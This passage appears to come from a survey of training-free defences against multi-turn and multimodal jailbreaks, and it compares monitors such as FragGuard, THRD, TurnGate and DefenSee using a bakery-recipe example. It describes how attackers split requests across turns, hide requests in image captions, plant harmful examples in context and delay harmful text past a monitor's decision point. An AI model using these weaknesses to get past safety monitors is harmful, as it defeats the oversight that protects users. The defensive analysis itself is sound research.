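The refusals at the second turn suggest that this happened to some extent. Without a defence, the judges rated 35.19% of GPT-4o's fictional scenes as harmful, but with FragGuard the refusal rate was 66.73%. GPT-4o's own refusals can explain only a small part of the gap, because the refusal rate with the whole-answer check was 8.27%, including any refusals by the model itself. FragGuard must therefore have replaced at least 23% of the answers even though the judges did not consider them harmful. This makes FragGuard considerably stricter than the judges who measured its success,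 but it does not show false alarms on ordinary use, since all of these answers came from an attack and some may have deserved a milder warning score.

### False alarms under the maximum rule

The maximum rule makes false alarms more likely with each additional score. Suppose each score exceeds the threshold for a harmless fragment with probability $q$, independently of the others. With $m$ defender models and $N$ fragments, the chance that FragGuard refuses a harmless answer is

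$$1 - (1-q)^{mN}.$$

The table assumes three defender models and $q = 1\%$.

| Length of answer | Fragments | Scores | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 tokens | 1 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 401 to 800 tokens | 2 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 3,601 to 4,000 tokens | 10 | 30 | 26.0% |

A model that seems accurate on single fragments can thus cause a quarter of all long answers to be refused. Splitting helps most with long texts, but the maximum rule also does the most harm there.

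In practice the scores are not independent, which lowers these figures. All three models may wrongly flag a harmless answer about chemistry, and both of its fragments are likely to deal with the same subject. If all the scores were wrong on exactly the same answers, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1% however many scores there were. The true rate lies between 1% and the figures in the table, assuming that an error in one score does not make errors in the others less likely.

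Errors by different language models can be strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If $k$ models have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

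$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured $\bar\phi = 0.391$, which reduces the nine models to 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, FragGuard's three models would be worth about 1.7. Kohli's formula describes majority votes rather than maximum scores, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a false-alarm rate for one fragment closer to 1.7% than to 3%.

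The same correlation weakens the defence. If the three models miss the same kinds of harm, adding the second and third catches fewer harmful answers than it would if their errors were independent.

Models' safety judgements may be less correlated than their answers on Kohli's language task. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often four judge models changed their verdict on clear-cut cases without good reason. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. If FragGuard's defender models behave similarly, combining them would improve detection more, and the figures in the table that assume independence would be more realistic.

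*KSAFE-MM* illustrates how much the rule for combining scores can matter. On one part of the benchmark, one judge counted 21.4% of answers as successful attacks and the other counted 23.3%. The rate was 30.9% if either judge's flag was enough and 13.8% if both had to flag the answer. Even two judges with similar overall strictness, then, often disagree about individual answers. These percentages include correct flags, so they are not false-alarm rates.

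FragGuard could instead require two of the three models to flag the same fragment. If each model independently flagged 1% of harmless fragments by mistake, the chance of a false alarm on one fragment would fall from 3.0% to 0.03%. But the defence would miss any harm that only one model detects. Das and colleagues did not compare the two rules, so it is unknown how much of FragGuard's success depends on requiring only one model to flag a fragment.

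Das and colleagues also provide almost no evidence about how FragGuard affects harmless requests. They tested one harmless question about a picture on the ChatGPT website. FragGuard left the answer unchanged, and they conclude that it does not reduce the model's usefulness. A defence that wrongly refused half of all harmless requests would pass such a test half the time. Measuring how often FragGuard wrongly refuses would take many harmless requests, including some that need long answers and some on sensitive subjects.

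### Harm that crosses a cut

FragGuard cuts the answer after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the 400-token mark falls within a sentence about the secret ingredient, so that the first fragment ends with "the flavour comes from" and the second begins with "grated orange peel". Neither fragment alone connects the orange peel with the biscuits. A model that read the whole answer would detect the connection.

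The same can happen when no sentence is cut. One fragment might explain what a process is for, while the next lists steps that look ordinary without that explanation. FragGuard scores the fragments instead of the whole answer, so it can let through an answer that the simpler check would have blocked, even though its average results are better.

Cutting an answer into fragments can also cause false alarms. A long answer about money may end with the disclaimer that MM-SafetyBench expects, so the first fragment looks like financial advice without one. If the heading "Never do any of the following" falls at the end of one fragment, the next may read like a list of recommendations. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a related problem with filters that treat an unfinished answer as if it were complete. It addresses this with a monitor trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers,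 with a label for every token. A defence that used this monitor would no longer be training-free.

Overlapping fragments would repair some of the cuts. If each fragment has $L$ tokens and shares $o$ tokens with the one before it, an answer of $n$ tokens, where $n > L$, needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{n-o}{L-o} \right\rceil$$

fragments. Any passage of up to $o$ tokens then appears complete in at least one of them. With 400-token fragments and an overlap of 100, a 768-token answer needs three fragments instead of two. The number of scores rises from six to nine, and the chance of a false alarm in the earlier example from 5.9% to 8.6%. An overlap of 100 tokens would easily cover the sentence about orange peel, but not an explanation and a list of steps that are 300 tokens apart.

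NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit already carries text over in this way. According to NVIDIA's guide, *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit by default checks new text in chunks of 200 tokens and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that the filter can evaluate a sentence that crosses the boundary. Das and colleagues did not test overlap.

Another option is to score the complete answer as well as its fragments. For a two-fragment answer, this also takes nine scores. It would catch harm that depends on distant parts of the answer, unless dilution hides it. Because adding scores can't lower the maximum, the combined check would block everything that either version blocks, including the false alarms of both.

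The defender models could also receive the user's latest message or a short summary of the conversation. This context would show what a list of quantities is for, and Llama Guard performs better when it sees the prompt, which suggests that it could help. But it would also expose the defenders to the attacker's wording and might dilute the harmful passage again. AutoDefense is a compromise in which the models infer the likely request from the answer without seeing the original. This works only if the answer contains enough clues, so it would probably be harder with isolated fragments.

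FragGuard releases nothing until it has scored every fragment, so it avoids two problems with filters that check an answer while the user is reading it. NVIDIA's default setting sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so a user may see harmful text before the filter stops the rest. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* notes that an attacker who knows when a monitor makes its decision could delay the harmful part until after that point. However, FragGuard makes the user wait for the complete answer and then for the slowest of the three defender models.

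## Scoring the whole conversation as it unfolds

FragGuard scores each answer on its own, so a request split into harmless questions can get past it. Other defences take the conversation into account. THRD, which is training-free in the strict sense, gives each new message a risk score that depends partly on earlier turns. SafeMT's moderator gives the protected model a description of the user's apparent intent, and TurnGate blocks the answer that would complete a harmful set of information.

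### Why scores for single turns are not enough

The simplest way to extend a single-turn filter to a conversation is to score every message separately and average the scores. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that an average cannot detect persistence. If every message has the score $s$, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i} = s,$$

so twenty mildly suspicious messages score the same as one.

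Corll's alternative takes the highest score of any single message and adds up to 0.45, depending on how many of the messages look suspicious. It adds more if they are suspicious in several ways or if the scores keep rising. Four messages that each score 0.5 give 0.95, above the blocking threshold of 0.7. On 10,654 conversations, this formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations.

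However, Corll's filter looks for fixed phrases, such as a claim that an administrator has approved something, and most of the test attacks consisted of sentences chosen because they contained such phrases. The formula caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks, whose messages each sound innocent. The bakery customer's questions about allergens and stale packets would each score zero, so the whole conversation would too. A defence has to read the questions together to detect that they amount to a request for the recipe.

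### The four modules of THRD

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for the current message with judgements of what came before it. Three of its four modules are language models with written instructions, and the fourth is a formula.

- The Turn-level Risk Assessor gives the current message $i$ a score $R_i$ from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest risk.
- The Historical Context Analyzer reads the conversation in order and classifies it as safe or unsafe. It considers the form of the conversation (such as role-play), changes in how sensitive the topic is, and whether the earlier turns lead towards a harmful goal.
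- The Response Evaluator judges whether the model's answer may help someone cause harm, even if it complies with policy. It runs when the message has medium risk, when the message has high risk but the history looks safe, or late in a conversation. The user has already received the answer by then, so this judgement affects only the next turn.
- The Decision Module combines the three results into one score.

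Let $h$ equal a constant $\gamma$ if the history was unsafe at the previous turn and 0 if it was safe. Let $a$ equal $\gamma$ if the previous answer may have helped someone cause harm and 0 otherwise. The score for turn $i$ is

$$F_i = R_i + \Lambda(R_i)\,\Omega, \qquad \Lambda(R) = 1 - \frac{R-1}{4}, \qquad \Omega = \sqrt{\alpha h^2 + \beta a^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The factor $\Lambda$ falls from 1 for a message with a score of 1 to 0 for a message with a score of 5, so earlier turns matter most when the current message looks harmless. Rearranging the formula gives

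$$F_i = R_i + \frac{\Omega}{4}\,(5 - R_i).$$

Earlier turns therefore move the score a fraction $\Omega/4$ of the way from $R_i$ to the maximum of 5.

If $F_{i-2} \le F_{i-1} \le F_i$, THRD adds a penalty $\delta$ for rising risk. It then has the model answer normally if the score is at most 2.0, or under additional safety constraints if the score is above 2.0 but at most 3.5. If the score is above 3.5, the model refuses the message, and it then refuses every later message in the conversation without evaluating it.

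THRD takes earlier turns into account by judging the history and the last answer, comparing three successive scores, and making refusals permanent. Unlike Corll's formula, THRD's does not add up evidence from all the turns.

Ma and colleagues intend the penalty rule for rising scores, but the formula also applies the penalty when three scores are equal. A harmless conversation in which every message scores 2 would therefore reach $2 + \delta$ at the third turn, and the model would start to answer under safety constraints.

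### A four-turn example

The thresholds of 2.0 and 3.5 come from Ma and colleagues. The other values in this example are illustrative: $\gamma = 2$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.3$. With these values, $\Omega$ is about 1.41 after one unfavourable judgement and 2 after a second.

| Turn | Customer's message | $R$ | Judgements from the previous turn | $F$ | With penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
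| 1 | Where do ginger biscuits come from? | 1 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | Normal answer |
| 2 | How do you get yours so crisp? | 2 | Both favourable | 2.0 | 2.0 | Normal answer |
| 3 | How much butter do you use per kilo of flour? | 3 | Both favourable | 3.0 | 3.3 | Constrained answer |
| 4 | How much sugar is in each biscuit? | 2 | Both unfavourable | 3.5 | 3.8 | Refusal |

At turn 3, the chatbot gives a rough range for the butter. The Response Evaluator flags that this may help the customer reconstruct the recipe, and the Historical Context Analyzer detects that the questions are approaching it. At turn 4, the score is $2 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$. The last three values of $F$ rise from 2.0 to 3.0 to 3.5, so the penalty applies and pushes the score over the threshold.

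In a new conversation, the question about sugar would score 2.0 and get a normal answer. But a customer with diabetes who had asked the first three questions out of curiosity would also get the refusal and couldn't ask anything else in that conversation.

The constants determine how much the history can affect the decision to refuse. Without the penalty or an earlier refusal, THRD refuses a message with a score of 3 only if $\Omega$ exceeds 1, a score of 2 only if it exceeds 2, and a score of 1 only if it exceeds 2.5. With the illustrative values, $\Omega$ never exceeds 2, so THRD would always answer a message with a score of 1 unless it had already refused an earlier message in the conversation.

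### Results against X-Teaming and Tempest

Ma and colleagues protected two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and attacked them with X-Teaming and Tempest. Tempest explores many branches of a conversation and builds on the model's partial compliance. For comparison, they applied PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, separately at every turn. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

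| Protected model | Defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
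| Llama-3-8B | THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

All three defences stopped most Tempest attacks, so following the conversation made little difference against them. Only THRD kept the success rate of X-Teaming attacks low on both models. It lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The comparison somewhat favours THRD, because neither PROACT nor SAGE was built for conversations. Ma and colleagues did not compare THRD with a monitor that reads all the user's messages, although such monitors also work without training and had existed since 2025.

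It is also unclear what some of the percentages are shares of. On a second set of 100 requests, from AdvBench, THRD's reported success rates were between 0.2% and 1.3%. Since 0.2% cannot be a share of 100 requests, at least some of the figures must be shares of something else, perhaps separate conversations. An attacker who tries several conversations for one request needs only one to succeed, so a rate per conversation would look lower than a rate per request.

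### Which parts of THRD matter

Ma and colleagues removed parts of THRD and repeated the X-Teaming attack on Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full THRD | 1.59% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Without the judgement of the last answer | 17.07% |
| Without the score for the current message | 25.37% |
| Without the judgement of the history | 26.07% |
| Without the judgements of the history and the last answer | 33.30% |
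| No defence | 86.7% |

Scoring the current message alone lowers the success rate from 86.7% to 33.30%, which is more than half of the total reduction. Adding the two judgements of earlier turns removes almost all of the remaining successes, and this is the best evidence that THRD benefits from scoring the whole conversation.

The evidence for the exact formula is much weaker. Ma and colleagues tried seven combinations of $\Lambda$ and $\Omega$, including a constant $\Lambda$ and a plain weighted sum, and the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time with each. The published formula gave the most similar results on the two models, but three alternatives did better on Qwen. Shuffling the history raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. Both experiments used Tempest, which the turn-by-turn defences already stop, so they were unlikely to show large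 differences. The standard version of THRD also scored 0.5%, 0.57% and 0.7% on Qwen in different experiments with the same attack and requests, so gaps of a few tenths of a percentage point may be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues also recorded when THRD first refused. Against X-Teaming, it first refused at turn 1 in 18.0% of attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama, and at turn 2 in 55.8% on Qwen and 61.8% on Llama. They conclude that over 70% of attacks can be detected only from turn 2 onwards. This is consistent with attackers starting with harmless messages, but it does not show that detection required the conversation history, because the second message may have looked suspicious by itself. THRD caught nearly all the attacks within three turns. Ma and colleagues expect attacks that spread their intent over much longer conversations to be harder to detect.

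### False alarms and permanent refusal

THRD's over-refusal rate of 12.4% on Qwen was measured on XSTest, whose prompts are single messages. $\Omega$ is therefore zero, the penalty cannot apply, and the result depends on the Turn-level Risk Assessor alone. Ma and colleagues found that most false alarms came from single words, such as "kill" in "kill the process". They tried three revised sets of instructions that directed the module towards the structure of the request, and the best of these produced the 12.4% rate. The knowledge and mathematics tests also consist of separate questions, so none of these tests measures how often THRD refuses requests in harmless conversations of ten or twenty turns.

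This gap matters under permanent refusal because a single false alarm ends the conversation. If each turn of a harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 18% of such conversations would end this way within 20 turns. But permanent refusal also lowered the attack success rate by 3.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile where security comes first, but accept that permanent refusal may be too strict for general use.

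THRD also evaluates each answer only after releasing it, so it can't withhold a harmful one. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a multi-turn attack, and that checking answers before release would take more computation. This is reasonable in the early turns, but if the last answer supplies the information the attacker still needs, the attacker already has it when the Response Evaluator runs.

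The tests covered only text, two small models, and attacks whose designers did not know about THRD. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack aimed at THRD's instructions or scoring formula might work better. The defence also depends on how well the model running its modules judges a conversation.

### SafeMT's moderator

Zhu and colleagues designed their moderator to guide the answer instead of scoring the risk. It reads the conversation together with its image and infers the harmful request behind them and the request's area, such as fraud or financial advice. The protected model receives the inferred request and the safety rule for that area as a system prompt before it answers.

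In the bakery example, the moderator might infer that the customer wants the secret recipe and supply a rule against revealing it. The chatbot could still talk about biscuits in general. The rules for legal, financial and health questions let the model give advice but require it to say it has no professional qualifications.

The moderator is a fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, so it is not strictly training-free. Zhu and colleagues trained only its language part, leaving the image encoder and connector unchanged, and kept 1,000 of SafeMT's 8,000 conversations for testing.

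The moderator clearly reduced harmful answers in all the open models tested except LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B. It also worked better than LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on single questions and answers. The moderator helped most in areas that require a professional licence, where models usually omit the disclaimer. In one published example, a conversation leads up to a request for satire claiming that men are naturally better at science. With the moderator, Qwen2-VL-7B explained why the stereotype is wrong instead of writing the satire or refusing outright.

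The two LLaVA-NeXT models hardly improved because they were poor at following the moderator's instructions. Fine-tuning them to follow instructions made the moderator much more effective, but it loses the advantage of leaving the protected model unchanged. With the moderator, both the 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Vision often refused when they could have given a safe answer.

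These refusals came in response to harmful conversations, so they do not show how the moderator affects ordinary ones. Because every SafeMT conversation derives from a harmful request, the moderator learned to find a harmful intention in every example and might attribute one to an innocent user. The test may also have been too easy, because SafeMT has four conversations of different lengths for each request. Unless Zhu and colleagues kept all four together when they split the data, the moderator could have been trained on a longer or shorter version of a test conversation.

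### Sequential monitors of decomposed requests

A sequential monitor is a separate model that rereads the conversation so far whenever a new message arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2025 to detect decomposition attacks. It evaluates only the user's requests and, in its basic form, needs no training. In the bakery example, it would assess what the questions about allergens, sugar and oven temperature have in common.

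Such a monitor can recognise an attack and still flag it at the wrong time. *SoK* recommends that evaluations report the earliest turn at which the harmful goal becomes identifiable. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* with 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. An AI agent carried out the requests with simulated tools. For each harmful conversation, a language model marked when the agent first committed to a harmful step. The harm window runs from that point to the action that completes the goal.

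The next table shows results with the open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the monitor, at false-alarm rates of at most 10%. The two percentages for a monitor may come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The conversation, for its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
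| The conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages quoted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the conversation increased detection by 15 to 17 percentage points. Most badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. An early flag still prevents the harm if the user is an attacker, so it is less serious than a missed attack. But when harmless users begin the same way, the monitor interrupts them too.

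The monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. With almost every model, the monitor that judged overall intent gave the refusal itself a risk score of at least 8 out of 10. A defence like this could block a conversation that the protected model had already handled correctly.

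### Judging the answer before release

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that a monitor also needs to see the answer the model is about to give. Suppose the bakery's customer has learned everything in the recipe except the amount of ginger, and now asks for it. Sending a draft answer of "15 grams" would complete the recipe, but replying that the amount is secret would do no harm. A monitor that reads only the customer's questions cannot tell which answer the chatbot is about to send.

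Let $h_{t-1}$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $q_t$ the new question, $\tilde r_t$ the draft answer and $g$ the harmful goal. Shen and colleagues define the closure turn as

$$t^* = \min\{t : \operatorname{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t, g) = 1\},$$

where $\operatorname{Suff}$ is 1 if the conversation, including the draft, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve $g$. If this never happens, $t^*$ is infinite. An ideal monitor lets every earlier answer through and blocks the one at $t^*$.

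Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, so it is not training-free in the strict sense either. They ran an adaptive attack on commercial models and recorded the closure turn of each successful conversation. This produced 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, which they matched with 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. They first trained TurnGate on the labelled turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the closure turn and penalise it for blocking too early, missing the closure turn or interrupting a harmless conversation.

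The table compares TurnGate with existing models on new requests. The last three columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Monitor | Sees the draft answer | Harmless conversations left alone | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simple monitor | Yes | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, sequential monitor | No | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
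| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Yes | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| TurnGate | Yes | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate missed far fewer attacks than the other monitors, although it still interrupted about one in six harmless conversations. The results do not show that access to the draft answer was the reason it missed fewer. With GPT-5.2, the simple monitor received the draft but missed nearly twice as many attacks as the sequential monitor, which did not receive it. The simple monitor also interrupted fewer harmless conversations, so part of the difference may come from a higher threshold for blocking. Training clearly mattered, because a version of TurnGate that received the same information but had only the supervised stage of training missed 37.9% of attacks. A fairer test of the draft's value would be to train a second monitor on the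 same conversations with the answers removed.

Qwen3Guard did much better in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), where a small version that read the whole transcript separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A lighter monitor that updates its score at each turn reached 0.929 on conversations that escalate gradually. AUROC does not account for the choice of threshold or the timing of the flag, and Shen and colleagues' harmless conversations closely resemble the harmful ones. A guard model that sorts finished transcripts well may therefore still fail to stop the harmful answer.

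TurnGate is also less reliable outside its training conditions. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. Attackers can also get past it by persisting. In live tests, an attacker who changed approach after every block succeeded on 26% of requests after one round of five attempts and on nearly 68% after five rounds.

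### What each defence would need to read images

THRD, TurnGate and the sequential monitors in these tests read only text, so they miss any images in the conversation. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a trained guard model, represents each turn of a multimodal conversation by the user's images, the user's text and the model's answer.

THRD's Turn-level Risk Assessor would have to read the current message and its images together. In the three-turn attack by Das and colleagues, the third message refers to something named only in the caption in the image, so a text-only module would receive just a vague question. The Historical Context Analyzer might still detect the attack if the model had repeated the caption in an earlier answer, but to do so reliably it would also need the earlier images.

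A written description of each picture would be simpler to store, but it may leave out a detail that matters later. Suppose the bakery's customer sends a photograph of the shop counter, which the system stores as "a counter with biscuits". Three turns later, the customer asks the chatbot to read the card behind the till. The description does not mention the card, so the history looks harmless. The Response Evaluator would also need the image whenever an answer refers to the image without saying what it shows.

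A sequential monitor that reads only the user's messages would need to process the pictures in them too, because it can't see the protected model's answers, where any descriptions of the pictures would appear. TurnGate would need a base model that can read images, and new training conversations in which the closure turn depends on a picture. Its weak transfer between chemistry and cybersecurity suggests that training on text alone might not work well for images. SafeMT's moderator already reads pictures, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with one image per conversation, so it would need further training on requests spread over several images.

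Even if THRD could read images, $\Omega$ would be zero against one-message attacks such as MIDAS and Text-DJ, so THRD would rely entirely on its score for that message. If the score is too low, the user receives the answer before the Response Evaluator examines it. A multimodal version of TurnGate could at least check the draft answer before the user receives it.

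## Defences that act on the prompt, the image or the model's internal state

THRD and the other conversation monitors check the exchange from outside the protected model. A developer can also change the model's input or how it computes its answer. AdaShield adds an instruction to the prompt, while ECSO and DefenSee turn the image into text. Another method inserts harmless examples, and TERM alters the model's internal activity while it generates its answer. None of these defences changes the model's weights.

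Almost all the evidence about these defences comes from tests with single messages. The exception is an experiment that tested the multi-turn attack MAPA against AdaShield and a trained guard model.

### AdaShield: a protective instruction

AdaShield, from 2024, tells the model to look for danger before it answers. It receives a picture $v$ and the user's text $Q$, leaves the picture unchanged and places an instruction $P$ before the text:

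$$\hat Q = P \oplus Q,$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. The instruction tells the model to check both the picture and the text for unsafe intent, to refuse if it finds any, and otherwise to answer normally. What comes out is the model's own answer or refusal.

A customer might send a bakery's chatbot a picture captioned "the secret biscuit recipe" and ask for details of whatever the caption names. AdaShield adds a reminder to check the picture, but the chatbot still has to connect the caption with the question on its own. The safety reminders tested against MIDAS had the same limitation.

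AdaShield-Static uses one handwritten instruction for every request. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* explains that in AdaShield-Adaptive, a second language model repeatedly rewrites that instruction using a small set of malicious requests. This produces a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack, and the defence picks the one that best matches each new picture and text. AdaShield-Adaptive needs examples of attacks but trains no model.

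According to *MTMCS-Bench*, the adaptive version can also skip the protective instruction when a request does not resemble the known attacks closely enough. This avoids some unnecessary refusals, but an attack made of innocent-looking messages might then get no instruction.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested six models, including LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on requests from MM-SafetyBench. The static version of the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 22.2% to 3.5%, and the adaptive version reduced it to 2.0%.

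### ECSO: replacing the picture with text

ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", also dates from 2024. It tries to make use of safety training on text, which is often stronger than safety training on images. Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, describe how it works:

1. The model answers the picture and text as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
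3. If the answer seems harmful, the model describes the picture in words, concentrating on what the user asked about.
4. ECSO removes the picture, and the model answers again from the user's text and the description.

In the bakery example, the chatbot would first write part of the recipe. If it recognised the problem, it would describe the picture as a card with the caption "the secret biscuit recipe" and answer again. The request would now be entirely in text, which the chatbot is more likely to refuse.

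ECSO removes the picture only if the model detects that its own answer is harmful, so it cannot help when the model misses a harmful answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues on MM-SafetyBench, ECSO lowered the attack success rate only from 47.3% to 43.0% for MiniGPT-4 and from 40.7% to 35.1% for a LLaVA model. They attribute its weakness to this dependence on the protected model's own safety training.

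### DefenSee: several views of one message

DefenSee, from December 2025, describes the picture before the protected model answers. Three tools examine the picture in parallel. One produces a heatmap of the regions that activate an image model most and least strongly, since an attacker might hide something in either. Another isolates the main subject from the background, and the third reads any text.

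GPT-4o then describes the heatmap regions and the main subject. DefenSee puts these descriptions, the text from the picture and the user's message into a template. The template contains instructions for the protected model to act as a security auditor, refuse if the combined request could lead to harm, and otherwise carry it out safely. DefenSee doesn't train a new model, but it relies on several existing ones, including one far more capable than the models it protected in the tests.

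To avoid unnecessary refusals, DefenSee first compares each request with small sets of malicious and benign examples. Let $\phi$ convert a picture and its text into a list of numbers, and let $\operatorname{sim}$ measure how similar two such lists are. For a request $x$, the scores are

$$s_{\text{mal}} = \max_m \operatorname{sim}(\phi(x), \phi(m)), \qquad s_{\text{ben}} = 1 - \max_b \operatorname{sim}(\phi(x), \phi(b)),$$

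where $m$ runs over the malicious examples and $b$ over the benign ones. The thresholds are 0.72 and 0.16.

Wang and colleagues give two incompatible rules for using these scores. In the main text, DefenSee activates if either score exceeds its threshold, but in the appendix both must. Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.80 to a known attack and 0.90 to a harmless example, so that $s_{\text{mal}} = 0.80$ and $s_{\text{ben}} = 0.10$. DefenSee would check this request under the first rule but let it through under the second. The difference matters for fragmented attacks because their parts are meant to resemble harmless requests.

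The table shows results on all 5,040 picture-and-text pairs in MM-SafetyBench. The attack success rate averages two measures, one that searches for refusal phrases and one that uses GPT-4o as a judge. The last column gives the share of 218 harmless requests that were refused. This is shown as a range over the two models because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which model.

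| Defence | Attack success, MiniGPT-4 | Attack success, LLaVA | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 40.7% | Not reported |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 35.1% | 3.2% to 3.9% |
| AdaShield-Static | 10.3% | 0.5% | 19.0% to 30.3% |
| AdaShield-Adaptive | 8.1% | 0.2% | 13.1% to 28.2% |
| DefenSee | 1.4% | 0.1% | 12.2% to 13.8% |

DefenSee stopped the most attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than AdaShield. However, Wang and colleagues chose its thresholds using requests from the same two benchmarks, so its results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new requests. Both protected models were also old by the end of 2025.

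Removing any one of the three views of the picture barely weakened the defence. On pictures that combine a generated scene with a drawn phrase, the full version failed on 1.79% of requests by the refusal-phrase measure. Without one of the views, it failed on between 1.90% and 2.26%, at most eight more failures out of 1,680 requests. Even removing the tool that reads text had little effect, perhaps because GPT-4o mentions the phrase when it describes the picture.

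### Inserting benign examples

When a prompt includes examples of questions and answers, the model tends to continue the pattern. An attacker can exploit this by supplying examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) proposes countering these examples with benign ones.

They treat the model as if it had a harmful mode $h$ and a safe mode, with each example in the context $C$ making one or the other more likely. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the harmful mode without any examples. If each of $k_h$ harmful examples contributes evidence $\alpha$ and each of $k_b$ benign ones contributes $\beta$ in the opposite direction, then

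$$P(h \mid C) = \sigma\Bigl(\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k_h\alpha - k_b\beta\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For example, let $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$. Eight harmful examples raise the probability of the harmful mode from 10% to 73%, and five benign examples then lower it to 27%.

Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-8B with images whose pixels they had slightly altered to make harmful answers more likely. As predicted, the attack's success rate rose, from 26.3% of requests without examples to 57.7% with eight harmful examples. Spreading the eight examples over several turns still gave 52.2%, so the attack does not depend on putting them all in one message.

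The defence first uses a detector to give the request and its accompanying examples a risk score between 0 and 1. It passes low-scoring requests to the model unchanged and refuses high-scoring ones. If the score is in between, it inserts five benign examples just before the request, after any examples the user supplied, and the model answers. The simpler method of inserting benign examples into every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4 when eight examples were used.

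This defence is not strictly training-free, because Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on 520 harmful and 520 harmless inputs, then used the same data to learn the two thresholds.

They also tested the defence on FigStep. Utility in the table is the average score on eight benchmarks of ordinary multimodal tasks.

| Model | FigStep, no defence | With ECSO | With AdaShield | With benign examples | Utility, no defence | Utility with benign examples |
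|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 11.5% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 79.1 | 78.9 |
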